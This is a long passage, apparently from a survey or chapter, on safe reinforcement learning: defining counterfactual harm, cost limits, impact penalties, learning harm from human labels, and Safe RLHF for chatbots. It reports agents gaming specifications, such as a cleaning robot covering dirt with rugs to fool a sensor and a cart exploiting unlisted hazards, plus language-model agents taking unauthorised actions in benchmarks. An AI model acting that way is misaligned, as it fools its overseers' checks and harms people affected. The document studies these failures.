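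The method needs a simulator that can replay the same disturbances with different actions. In these experiments, this added 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for the lorry. Vaskov and colleagues designed both default policies by hand, and the learned policies sometimes avoided violations that the defaults did not. A violation can therefore have zero harm even if it was avoidable. For example, if the lorry could have steered around an obstacle but would have hit it under the default policy of braking, a collision no worse than the default's counts as harmless.

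### Harm at each decision

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a related idea to recorded medical data. They define the *harm rate* of an action $a$ in state $x$ as the share of people in that state for whom it has a worse immediate outcome than a reference action $a'$:

$$\text{HR}(x; a, a') = P\bigl(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\bigr).$$

Their algorithm subtracts $\beta$ times this rate from the outcome at each step and then learns as usual. They show that this gives the same policy as maximising the outcome with a suitable limit on the total discounted harm rate.

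In a small example of the trade-off between total outcome and harm, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms the patient in half of the cases, meaning that the patient would have done better with medication. Surgery the first time and medication the second gives a total of 29 and harms the patient in a quarter of the cases.

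Li and colleagues also tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 months of records, with four possible drug combinations. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.27. Depending on the settings, their policies had average outcomes between 4.9 and 5.7 and harm rates between 0.07 and 0.13. Compared with the policy that ignored harm, they cut the harm rate by half to three-quarters and lowered the average outcome by 6 to 19%. The recorded treatment did worse than all of these policies on both measures, with an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.38.

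The harm rates in this test are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on two drugs at once. The definition also covers only immediate outcomes, which would be a serious gap for the cart. If the cart drives on towards a patient until it is too late to stop, it touches nobody at the step where it should have braked, and by the step where it hits the patient, braking would no longer help. Neither decision has a worse immediate outcome than braking, so the harm rate is zero at both steps. Vaskov and colleagues avoid this by comparing the whole future from each state, so their method counts the harm at the first step, when braking would still have prevented the collision.

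### Which default?

Every number in this section depends on the default, and changing the default can change whether an action counts as harmful. The late cart harms 10 patients in 100 if the default is that a porter brings the medicine on time, but it may harm nobody if the default is that no medicine comes at all.

Richens and colleagues accept this and offer no general rule for choosing the default. They regard it as part of the question, just as a drug trial has to specify what the drug is compared with. A doctor who withholds the standard treatment harms the patient if the default is to give it, whereas a passer-by with no duty of care who does nothing has failed to help but has not done harm.

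Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a default action can then never count as harmful. If a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but the obvious default is the standard medicine. Richens and colleagues reply that comparing with no treatment instead gives the expected answer. This works for a person judging one case afterwards, but a designer who trains an agent has to fix the default beforehand, and nothing the default does will then count as harm. If the hospital's default policy for the cart is to drive at full speed past open doors, collisions from driving that way will not count as harm.

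### A rival definition

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms a person if the person ends up below that level and choosing that action over an alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. They think it is a strength that people can disagree about the level. For example, not tipping a waiter counts as harm only where tips are expected, as in the United States.

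Beckers and colleagues also use a more elaborate test of causation, which matters when something else would have caused the same harm anyway. Suppose the cart knocks over a visitor a second before a runaway bed would have done so. Without the cart, the visitor would have had the same injury, so the formula for counterfactual harm gives zero. In the more elaborate test, we can hold other facts as they actually were, including that the bed hit nobody. The visitor would then have been unhurt without the cart, so by this test the cart caused the injury.

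Richens and colleagues can get the same answer with a version of their formula that ignores the action's effect on the bed. But they don't want to ignore such effects in every case. If the cart had pushed the visitor aside to save them from something worse, the effect on that other danger would be the reason for the push. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to ignore lets the modeller tailor the result.

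The definitions also give different amounts of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate in *Quantifying Harm* that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, while Richens and colleagues get 0 and 10%. The 16% are patients who die after treatment 1 but would have lived with treatment 2. All 20% who die after treatment 2 count as harmed, because the treatment killed them before the disease could. Beckers and colleagues prefer their figures because they take a cure as the default. If the default were no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody would harm nobody, and would be preferable to one that uses treatment 2.

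That conclusion follows only if the hospital minimises harm and nothing else. Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the harm from the expected utility. Treatment 2 then scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 is better if $\lambda$ is below 3. They also argue against the rival definition with a case in which an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy then shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second enemy would have shot the soldier instead. The rival definition holds fixed the fact that the second enemy didn't shoot. The rescue would then have succeeded, so the definition counts the officer as having harmed the soldier, although the soldier would have died either way.

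The amount of computation required may decide which definition to use for training an agent. The definition with a default level of well-being requires a search over all alternative actions and all sets of facts to hold fixed, which is intractable in large models. Beckers and colleagues expect most models of harm to be small, but a robot's are not. Vaskov and colleagues chose the definition with a default action because a default policy is easier to specify for a moving machine than a default level of well-being.

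### Can anyone measure what did not happen?

Outcome data alone are usually consistent with a wide range of harm. In the example of the two treatments, a perfect trial would find that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with either treatment. The harm from each treatment could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper end of the range when the causal model is unknown. This is cautious, but it gives both treatments a harm of 0.2, so it does not distinguish them.

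The alternative is to make an assumption that the data can't confirm, as Li and colleagues do about the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome by 1, and outcomes under both actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is then 24% if the outcomes are uncorrelated, 16% if the correlation is 0.5, and zero if it is 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations. In the HIV test they tried 0, 0.5 and 1, and harm fell at all three. However, they report the same harm rate at all three for the policy that ignores harm, even though that rate depends on the correlation in their formula. The test therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

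A simulator can replay the same random events with a different action, which removes the problem for simulated harm. For the real cart, a hospital could record how people moved and replay the recording with the default policy. But a nurse who stepped aside for the cart would have walked somewhere else without it, and the recording doesn't show where.

### Counting every injury

A hospital may still want $H$ to include every injury, whoever causes it, because it has a duty of care to its patients and a broken hip is just as bad for the patient if the cart wasn't involved. An indicator of all injuries also needs no default or causal model. Unlike a limit on counterfactual harm, it gives the cart a reason to prevent accidents, for instance by warning people about a wet floor.

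But the same cost also rewards preventing injuries by unacceptable means. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by and use the organs to save five patients. Counting deaths favours the killing, because one person dies instead of five. If the default is that everyone's present state of health continues, killing the passer-by harms that person, while leaving the patients alone harms nobody. Like the count of deaths, an indicator of all injuries would favour a cart that knocks down one person to stop five others from slipping.

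A default can include duties to help. If the hospital's default policy has the cart stop and call a nurse whenever someone has fallen, then driving past a fallen patient counts as harm to the extent that the call would have helped. The hospital could also limit the harm that the cart causes and add a reward for warnings and calls, while keeping the total number of injuries as a statistic for staff to watch. It would still need a separate rule against closing the fire doors if that reward, or anything else, gave the cart a reason to close them, because a harm limit that considers only injuries doesn't count being locked out as harm.

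## Harms missing from the set

Almost any harmful set that a person writes down leaves out some harms, as a limit that covers only injuries does. The indicator cost is 0 both in states the designer judged harmless and in states the designer never considered, so an agent seeking more reward within its limit cannot tell them apart.

For example, the cart has to wait somewhere between deliveries. $H$ contains only contact with people, and the limit is an average of 2 seconds per round. The cart has three places to wait:

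| Waiting place | Deliveries per round | Seconds of contact | Blocks a fire door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy corridor | 10 | 6 | no |
| Across a fire door | 9 | 0 | yes |
| Its own bay | 7 | 0 | no |

Without the limit, the cart would always wait in the corridor. With the limit, the best policy is to wait in the corridor in a third of rounds and across the fire door in the other two thirds. This policy averages 9.3 deliveries and never uses the cart's bay. The limit cuts contact from 6 seconds to 2, but it also leads the cart to block the fire door, and the recorded cost does not include this.

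The cart can end up in front of the fire door without any information about fires, because that spot and the bay both have zero cost and the fire door allows two more deliveries. Once the hospital adds blocked fire doors to $H$, the cart will go back to its bay, unless there is another convenient spot that nobody has listed, such as the floor in front of a defibrillator.

One documented example is the vase in Safety Gym's Goal1 environments, which the robot can hit without incurring a cost. In Goal2, which has more vases, Ray and colleagues assign a cost of 1 for hitting one. Similarly, hitting a pillar incurs a cost in Push2 but not in Push1. The designers left out the vase knowingly, but the robot receives the same cost of 0 as it would if they had forgotten it. If the quickest way around a dangerous area leads through the vase, and pushing the vase aside takes little time, the best policy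 is to take that route.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure similar damage by language-model agents, which work from a user's request rather than a cost limit. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), leading coding agents completed over 95% of their tasks, but only 37% without unintended harm. Its tasks were built to expose this failure, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of all runs, and 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests, the agent did something the user had not authorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate of unauthorised actions differed by a factor of 4.7 between models with similar completion rates, so completion rates are a poor guide to side effects.

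A designer could reverse the default, as a check for authorisation does, by listing the allowed states and giving every other state a cost of 1. If the cart may wait only in its bay, waiting across the fire door has a cost of 1 even if nobody has thought about fires. But so does every harmless state that the designer failed to list. The list can also allow harmful states by mistake. A test that checks only whether the cart is in its bay would still pass if someone had left an oxygen cylinder there.

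### Do constraints only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues discuss an objection to their own proposal. Critics say that constraints move the alignment problem (getting an agent to behave as its users intend) without solving it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the problem arises mostly because designers write faulty rewards. Constrained learning still needs a reward and usually needs hand-written costs as well, and a mistake in those costs can make the agent unsafe.

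An agent can also exploit a faulty reward while satisfying every safety constraint, as Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*.

Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They are right, and a learned cost can even cover hazards that nobody has written down. If porters never leave a trolley across the fire door, even though it would save them time, their behaviour is evidence that the place is off limits. But according to *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025), when the reward is known, an action that an expert avoids must carry extra cost only if it would have earned more reward than what the expert did. So if porters never had a reason to stop near the fire door, their behaviour is consistent with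 a cost of 0 there.

Later work mostly supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that "don'ts" transfer between tasks better than goals do. Yue and colleagues compare learning a separate cost with learning a correction to the reward. They prove that a learned cost preserves safety in a new environment, in the critical regions it shares with the old one. A correction to the reward may not, because different rewards or dynamics can cancel it. For example, a learned penalty of 1 for squeezing past a patient outweighs a gain of 0.8 from delivering linen sooner, but not a gain of 3 from delivering urgent blood. A separate cost with a limit of zero forbids the squeeze in both cases. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) likewise proves that its method for learning constraints guarantees safety, while methods that infer only a reward cannot.

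Experiments also show that learned constraints can transfer, though this depends on the method. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned constraints from a simulated four-legged robot, then imposed them on the same robot with two legs disabled and on a simple point robot with a different reward. Both robots performed at expert level. Constraints from two comparison methods were so restrictive that the agents earned less than an agent trained without constraints. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) reused learned constraints on a real robot arm that carried trays and followed walls.

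However, a cost reused in a new setting still omits the same harms. A cost for touching people is useful in any hospital, but it doesn't penalize harms involving fire doors. Some prohibitions also depend on the task, since a robot that helps patients out of bed has to touch them.

A separate cost seems to be safer to reuse than a reward correction, but later evidence suggests that it is harder to learn. This evidence counts against the remaining reply, which is that separating goals from prohibitions should make learning easier because the algorithm searches a narrower set of solutions. In Yue and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for a separate cost than for a reward correction by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. These are upper bounds, so the real difference may be much smaller, but they also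 found in experiments that the separate cost was slower to learn.

### Omitted or underestimated

An agent can underestimate even a hazard that is on the list if it predicts the hazard's cost badly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in learned simulators, distinguishes this prediction error from a specification error, in which the reward, cost or constraint omits the hazard and is therefore wrong even if every prediction is right. It attributes each failure to the earliest stage at which something went wrong, so a bad plan may be the fault of the model that predicted its consequences, rather than of the planner or the list of hazards.

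The usual check, which compares predicted costs with recorded ones, finds only one of these faults. If the cart's model predicts 1.3 seconds of contact per round and its sensors record 2, the hospital can see the error and correct the model, or adjust the multiplier using recorded costs. When the cart blocks the fire door, the predicted and recorded costs are both 0, so the check shows no error. As with the forgotten drip line, more data won't reveal the problem, so the hospital has to learn of it some other way, perhaps from a fire inspection or a complaint.

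Wang and colleagues make the same point about studies that train agents with a cost inside a learned simulator. Meeting the cost limit there does not prove that the simulator predicted the real cost correctly or that the cost included every relevant harm.

Omitting a harm from $H$ can also affect the learned model. Some models keep only the information that helps with the task, and Wang and colleagues warn that this may leave out facts that matter for safety. If neither the reward nor the cost depends on which doors are fire exits, such a model may not represent that distinction. The hospital might then have to retrain the model as well as the policy after adding fire doors to $H$.

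### A robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a cost aimed at known gaps. A simulated robot moves on a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. The reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts clean-looking squares, including covered ones. The true objective is to put dirt in the bin, but the robot isn't rewarded for this.

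When Osei trained the robot on the sensor's reward alone, the robot covered two patches and delivered none. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covered patch and another 1 if the run ended with the robot still carrying dirt. Osei subtracted twice this cost from the reward, which is a fixed penalty rather than a cost limit. The new policy covered no patches and delivered two of the four within the 40 steps allowed. Both policies ended with the same sensor score, so the improvement could not have been detected from that score.

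Osei also proves an exact relation between the three quantities. Any patch that no longer looks dirty at the end of a run is either under a rug, in the bin or still on board the robot. For every run, therefore,

$$\text{gain in sensor score} = \text{patches delivered} + \text{total cost}.$$

For the new policy, this gives 3 = 2 + 1. The robot covered nothing, so the remaining cost of 1 must come from a patch it was still carrying at the end, although Osei describes the policy as free of such behaviour.

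If a designer also enforced a hard cap $K$ on the cost of each run, the robot would deliver at least as many patches as the gain in sensor score minus $K$. Osei didn't test a hard cap, and the guarantee depends on the cost covering every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also push $u$ patches under a cupboard, the gain in sensor score would equal the patches delivered plus the cost plus $u$. The robot could then raise its sensor score at zero cost without delivering any patches.

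Osei therefore had to know both tricks in advance. The robot also needed demonstrations of proper cleaning, because the penalty discouraged hiding dirt but didn't teach the robot to deliver any. Half of each training batch came from 20 demonstration runs. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the original robot. Osei also trained and tested the robot on a single layout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fix works in another room.

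### Penalties that need no list

Another approach is to avoid listing harms at all. Many accidents destroy something that can't be restored, so a designer could penalise the agent for losing options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in the last step. Their penalty is

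$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\bigl\{R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\bigr\},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $R(x; s)$ measures how easily the agent can reach state $s$ from state $x$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach $s$ eventually and 0 if it can't. The agent's reward falls by a fixed multiple of $d$ at each step.

For example, if the cart breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Those are half of all states, so the penalty is 1/2, even though nobody listed vases as fragile. A second vase adds 1/4 and a third adds 1/8, so a cart that has already broken several has little reason to avoid breaking the next. The state must also record whether each vase is whole, so someone has to decide which objects to include.

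This penalty would miss the blocked fire door. The cart can drive away at any time, so parking there doesn't reduce its own options, but it does reduce those of the people who may need the exit.

The choice of baseline also affects behaviour, much as the default does for counterfactual harm. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small grid worlds. When they compared each state with the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they compared it with a world where the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in the last step avoided both problems. However, they tuned the weight on each penalty using a hidden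 score of how well the agent did what its designers wanted, and a hospital would not have such a score.

Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), generalises the idea by penalising changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, instead of counting reachable states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method made agents in grid worlds cautious but still effective, even when the other goals were random.

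One objection is that irreversible acts can be good, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, an example from Krakovna and colleagues. Ray and colleagues object to reversibility as a definition of safety for the same reason. Hospitals deliver medicine for patients to take, which also can't be undone. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a penalty rather than a strict rule, so that enough reward can justify breaking the eggs. But enough reward can also justify breaking the vase, and the designer again has to choose how heavily to weigh the penalty against the reward.

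If the penalty measures the wrong thing, no weight on it will be right. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste that is harmless. With a high weight on the penalty, the plant shuts down, and with a low weight it may release the toxic waste. The designer could assign different values to different effects, but could get those values wrong. Lindner and colleagues also note that doing nothing is a poor baseline for a car on a motorway, where it probably leads to a crash.

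They suggest that a large penalty could instead prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback. People could then approve breaking the eggs and protect the vase without setting an exchange rate beforehand. But the agent still wouldn't ask about the fire door if the penalty for it were zero.

Scaling these methods is also difficult. The exact version of Krakovna and colleagues' penalty compares every pair of states, so 1,000 states require a million comparisons. They consider it impractical beyond grid worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three limitations of attainable utility preservation: it requires solving for the best policy under each of the other goals, offers no principled way to choose the penalty's weight for a desired level of safety, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their successor method accepts almost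 any scores of the agent's actions and raises the weight after observed losses, but someone still has to decide what counts as a loss.

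## Learning the harmful set from human judgements

Hospital staff may recognise some harms that the hospital cannot write a test for. For example, a nurse who watches a recording can often tell whether a cart frightened a confused patient, even though nobody has a formula for this. The designer can collect such judgements and estimate $H$ from them.

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) have a reviewer watch a run and label each segment safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. They expect people to apply this rule more consistently than one that depends on how many unsafe states occurred.

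The label doesn't say which moment was unsafe. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its states are safe, and a network could learn those by fitting the product to the labels. For long segments, however, the product is close to zero and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every state the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data, it estimates the probability that a state is safe as

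$$\hat p(s) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s) + n_{\text{unsafe}}(s)},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}(s)$ are the numbers of times $s$ occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if $\hat p(s)$ is below one half, and 0 otherwise. (Strictly, they classify pairs of a state and an action.)

Suppose a nurse labels 100 one-minute recordings of the cart, and 30 of them contain contact. For simplicity, each situation below lasts one step in every recording where it occurs.

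| Situation | Safe recordings | Unsafe recordings | Estimated probability of being safe | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Narrow doorway | 16 | 24 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Touching someone | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1 |

The doorway is harmless, but people tend to crowd beyond it, so most recordings that show the doorway also contain contact, and the classifier marks it as harmful. Shorter recordings would reduce this error. If the nurse labelled ten-second clips, perhaps only 4 of the 40 clips with the doorway would also contain contact, and the estimate would rise to 0.9. Only labelling every step separately is certain to remove the error, but it is also the most work for the nurse.

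Chirra and colleagues regard this error as cautious. A truly unsafe state never occurs in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0 and its learned cost is 1. The learned cost can therefore be too high but never too low, so any policy that keeps it within the limit also keeps the true cost there. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that every state occurs in the data.

This caution reduces reward, since a cart with a limit of zero could no longer use the doorway. In one test, raising the limit to allow for the overcount improved performance. But the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overcount, and the designer doesn't know how large the overcount is.

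On 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the method came within about 80% of the performance of the best run of an agent that knew the true cost. For tasks with small obstacles, it needed a label for every step. Chirra and colleagues also reused a cost learned from a simple point-like robot to train the four-legged Doggo to reach a goal, with a cost limit of 40. Doggo's average cost was 37.3, compared with 40.9 when it trained on the true cost, and it earned slightly less reward.

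### One label for a whole run

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, use a single label for each run, or for part of one. It records whether the total cost exceeded a budget, and their method, TraCeS, knows neither the cost nor the budget. After each step, a network estimates the probability $\hat P_t$ that the run is still safe. The step's score is the ratio of the new estimate to the old one, so the scores multiply to the estimate for the whole run:

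$$\hat P(\text{run is safe}) = \prod_t q_t, \qquad q_t = \frac{\hat P_t}{\hat P_{t-1}}, \qquad \hat P_{-1} = 1.$$

If a step lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.45, its score is 0.5, and if the estimate doesn't change, its score is 1. The learned cost is $-\log q_t$, which is zero for a score of 1 and grows as the score falls. TraCeS assumes that the estimate never rises, because later good behaviour can't undo earlier harm.

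This cost doesn't quite recover $H$. In the tests, the true cost was an indicator with a budget of 25 harmful steps. The learned cost typically peaked around the step where the count reached 25, with smaller spikes at other harmful steps. The label changes only when the budget runs out, so the second harmful step seems much less serious than the one that exhausts the budget, although the indicator gives both the same cost. Such a cost depends on the history of the run, as the rule about contamination does, so TraCeS adds a learned summary of that history to the agent's state.

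The designer still has to choose what fraction of runs may be unsafe. Low and Kumar require at least 90% of runs to be safe, and train with a limit of $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$ on the expected sum of the learned costs. This limit is stricter than the original requirement. If 99% of runs have an estimated safety of 1 and the other 1% have 0.00001, the average is 0.99, but the expected sum is about 0.115, over the limit. But they then discount the costs, which loosens the limit, so meeting it no longer guarantees that 90% of runs are safe.

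In all 12 tasks, the final policies' average true cost was within the budget. On the eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, they averaged 11 to 24 harmful steps. Training on those tasks took about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs on average, in addition to the labelled data that Low and Kumar used beforehand. If each run were one of the cart's hour-long rounds, someone would have to watch at least 2,700 hours of video.

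### Comparisons and rare disasters

Reviewers can also compare two runs and say which was safer. The usual way to turn comparisons into costs is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a reviewer judges run 1 safer than run 2 depends on the difference between their costs:

$$P(\text{1 safer than 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat C_2 - \hat C_1)}}.$$

The probability is 50% if the two runs have equal costs and 88% if run 2's cost is higher by 2. Researchers often add safe and unsafe labels, which push the costs of safe runs below zero and those of unsafe runs above it. The limit on the average learned cost is then zero.

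*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that a model can rank and classify every run correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose the cart makes ten rounds, with contact limited to an average of 2 seconds per round. Nine rounds have no contact, and in the tenth the cart pins someone for 100 seconds.

| | Each of nine rounds | Tenth round | Average |
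|---|---|---|---|
| True cost minus the limit | −2 | 98 | 8 |
| Learned cost | −2 | 5 | −1.3 |

The learned cost correctly ranks the tenth round last and puts it on the unsafe side of zero. But the average learned cost is below zero, so the policy seems acceptable even though its true average is 10 seconds. Li and colleagues argue that such errors are likely because real costs often have a long tail of very bad runs, in which one violation leads to others, while the Bradley–Terry model tends to produce symmetric costs.

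The model is trained to score unsafe runs above a margin rather than just above zero. The table shows the true costs of the final policies on three navigation tasks.

| Task (limit) | True cost known | Comparisons and labels | With the margin | Segment labels (Chirra and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 8.20 |
| Push (35) | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 20.05 |
| Button (40) | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 4.26 |

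Adding the margin brought the average cost from over the limit to within it on all three tasks. The reward fell only slightly on two of them, but by about a fifth on Push. The method of Chirra and colleagues was much too cautious here, with a reward of 5.8 on the Goal task compared with 23.4 for the method with the margin. This fits their own analysis of the overcount.

The margin has to be about the right size. A margin of 1 worked well and a margin of 2 made the agent too cautious, but Li and colleagues established this by comparing the learned costs with the true ones, which a hospital wouldn't have. They also adjust the margin during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. Matching the shares doesn't determine how bad the unsafe runs are, since in the example one round in ten is unsafe whether the contact lasts 5 seconds or 100. A hospital that limits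 only the share of unsafe rounds, as Low and Kumar do, doesn't need to know how bad each one is.

### Language models and Safe RLHF

Suppose the hospital also has a chatbot that answers patients' questions. The "state" is now a prompt and the chatbot's response, and $H$ contains the pairs in which the response is harmful. Nobody can write an exact test for this set either.

Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train the chatbot to earn a high reward from that model. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced a version with a separate cost. Crowdworkers labelled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained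 a reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model.

In Safe RLHF, the sign of the cost $C(x,y)$ serves as an indicator of whether response $y$ to prompt $x$ is harmful, with a positive cost meaning "harmful" and a negative cost meaning "harmless". The value of the cost also varies by degree. It is higher the worse a harmful response seems, and lower the safer a harmless one seems. The average of $C$ is therefore not the share of harmful responses, as it would be for an indicator that is 1 for every harmful response and 0 for every harmless one.

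Dai and colleagues wanted $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every response. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they required only that

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where the average is over prompts and responses. They describe $d$ as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but the average doesn't determine that probability.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". In the paper's example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half of its responses are harmful. If every harmless response cost −10 and every harmful one cost 5, the model could meet the limit with up to two-thirds of its responses harmful. It can also offset the cost of harmful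 responses by making its harmless ones even more cautious.

With an indicator, the two responses would cost 0 and 1, and making the first more cautious could not lower their average of 0.5. But a positive limit would still apply to an average over prompts. If 5% of questions are about overdoses, a chatbot that answers all of them harmfully and everything else harmlessly meets a limit of 0.05, like the cart that touched people in only one ward. The mix of prompts therefore matters as much as the limit. Dai and colleagues changed that mix in each of their three rounds of training, partly to include new prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

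### Limits on every response

Peng and colleagues replace the cost with $\max(C, 0)$, so that harmless responses cost 0 and harmful ones keep their original cost. The average is then zero only if the model never gives a harmful response, which a limit of zero on an indicator would also require. They tested this on a model whose average original cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were harmful. Further training with a limit on the average original cost did not make the model safer, but training with the new cost reduced harmful responses.

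Most other successors keep a constraint on the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) first states the constraint for every possible response, then relaxes it to an average because the stricter version is hard to satisfy with a neural network. A language model normally gives every sequence of words a nonzero probability, so if any harmful response exists, no such model could meet the stricter constraint exactly.

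Their contribution is a cheaper way to train under the relaxed limit. For a given Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the best model $\pi$ satisfies

$$r(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + k(x),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages departures from it, and $k(x)$ depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, $k(x)$ cancels. Du and colleagues first train a model on helpfulness comparisons and use it to work out the difference in reward. The equation then gives the difference in cost, so they can train the final model directly on comparisons of harm. This takes two models instead of the three in Safe RLHF.

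In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate the multiplier from a small set of prompts, without retraining the language model. In the version that worked best, the model generates several responses to each question, and the system returns the one with the highest reward minus the cost weighted by the multiplier. This method also limits only the average cost.

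*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than only their average. For every score $z$, the new model must not produce costs above $z$ more often than a reference model does. At $z = 0$, this means the new model can give harmful responses as often as the reference model but no more often, however safe its other responses are.

### Guarantees about a learned cost

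Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the risk that a model meets the average limit in training only by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under a deliberately strict limit and then tests it on prompts it has not seen. For $m$ test responses with average cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it calculates an upper bound

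$$U = \bar C + t\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $t$ is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large test. If $U$ is at most zero, the method returns the model, and otherwise it reports "No Solution Found". For example, suppose the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 6. With 1,000 test responses, $U$ is about 0.04 and the model fails. With 4,000, it is about −0.08 and the model passes.

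In 30 trials at 90% confidence, HC-RLHF never returned a model that violated the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, a run of 30 trials would have no violations only about 4% of the time. But the guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. It also covers only the average of the learned cost, so a model could pass with half of its answers harmful, as in the example with costs of −10 and 5.

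Comparisons alone also can't determine which cost separates harmless from harmful, because adding 3 to every cost changes no comparison. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. We can therefore infer little about harm from a guarantee that the average cost is below zero until someone checks the costs against safety labels.

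Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train the cost model on safety labels alone, without comparisons between responses. They object that comparisons force the model to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost, which can push a harmless response's cost above zero. Comparisons also outnumber labels, since five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels. Their costs lie between 0 and 1, so a harmless response can't have a large negative cost.

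To compare the two kinds of cost model, human experts checked the results of both on the same 1,000 responses from a model trained with Safe RLHF.

| Cost model | Responses marked safe | Confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 |

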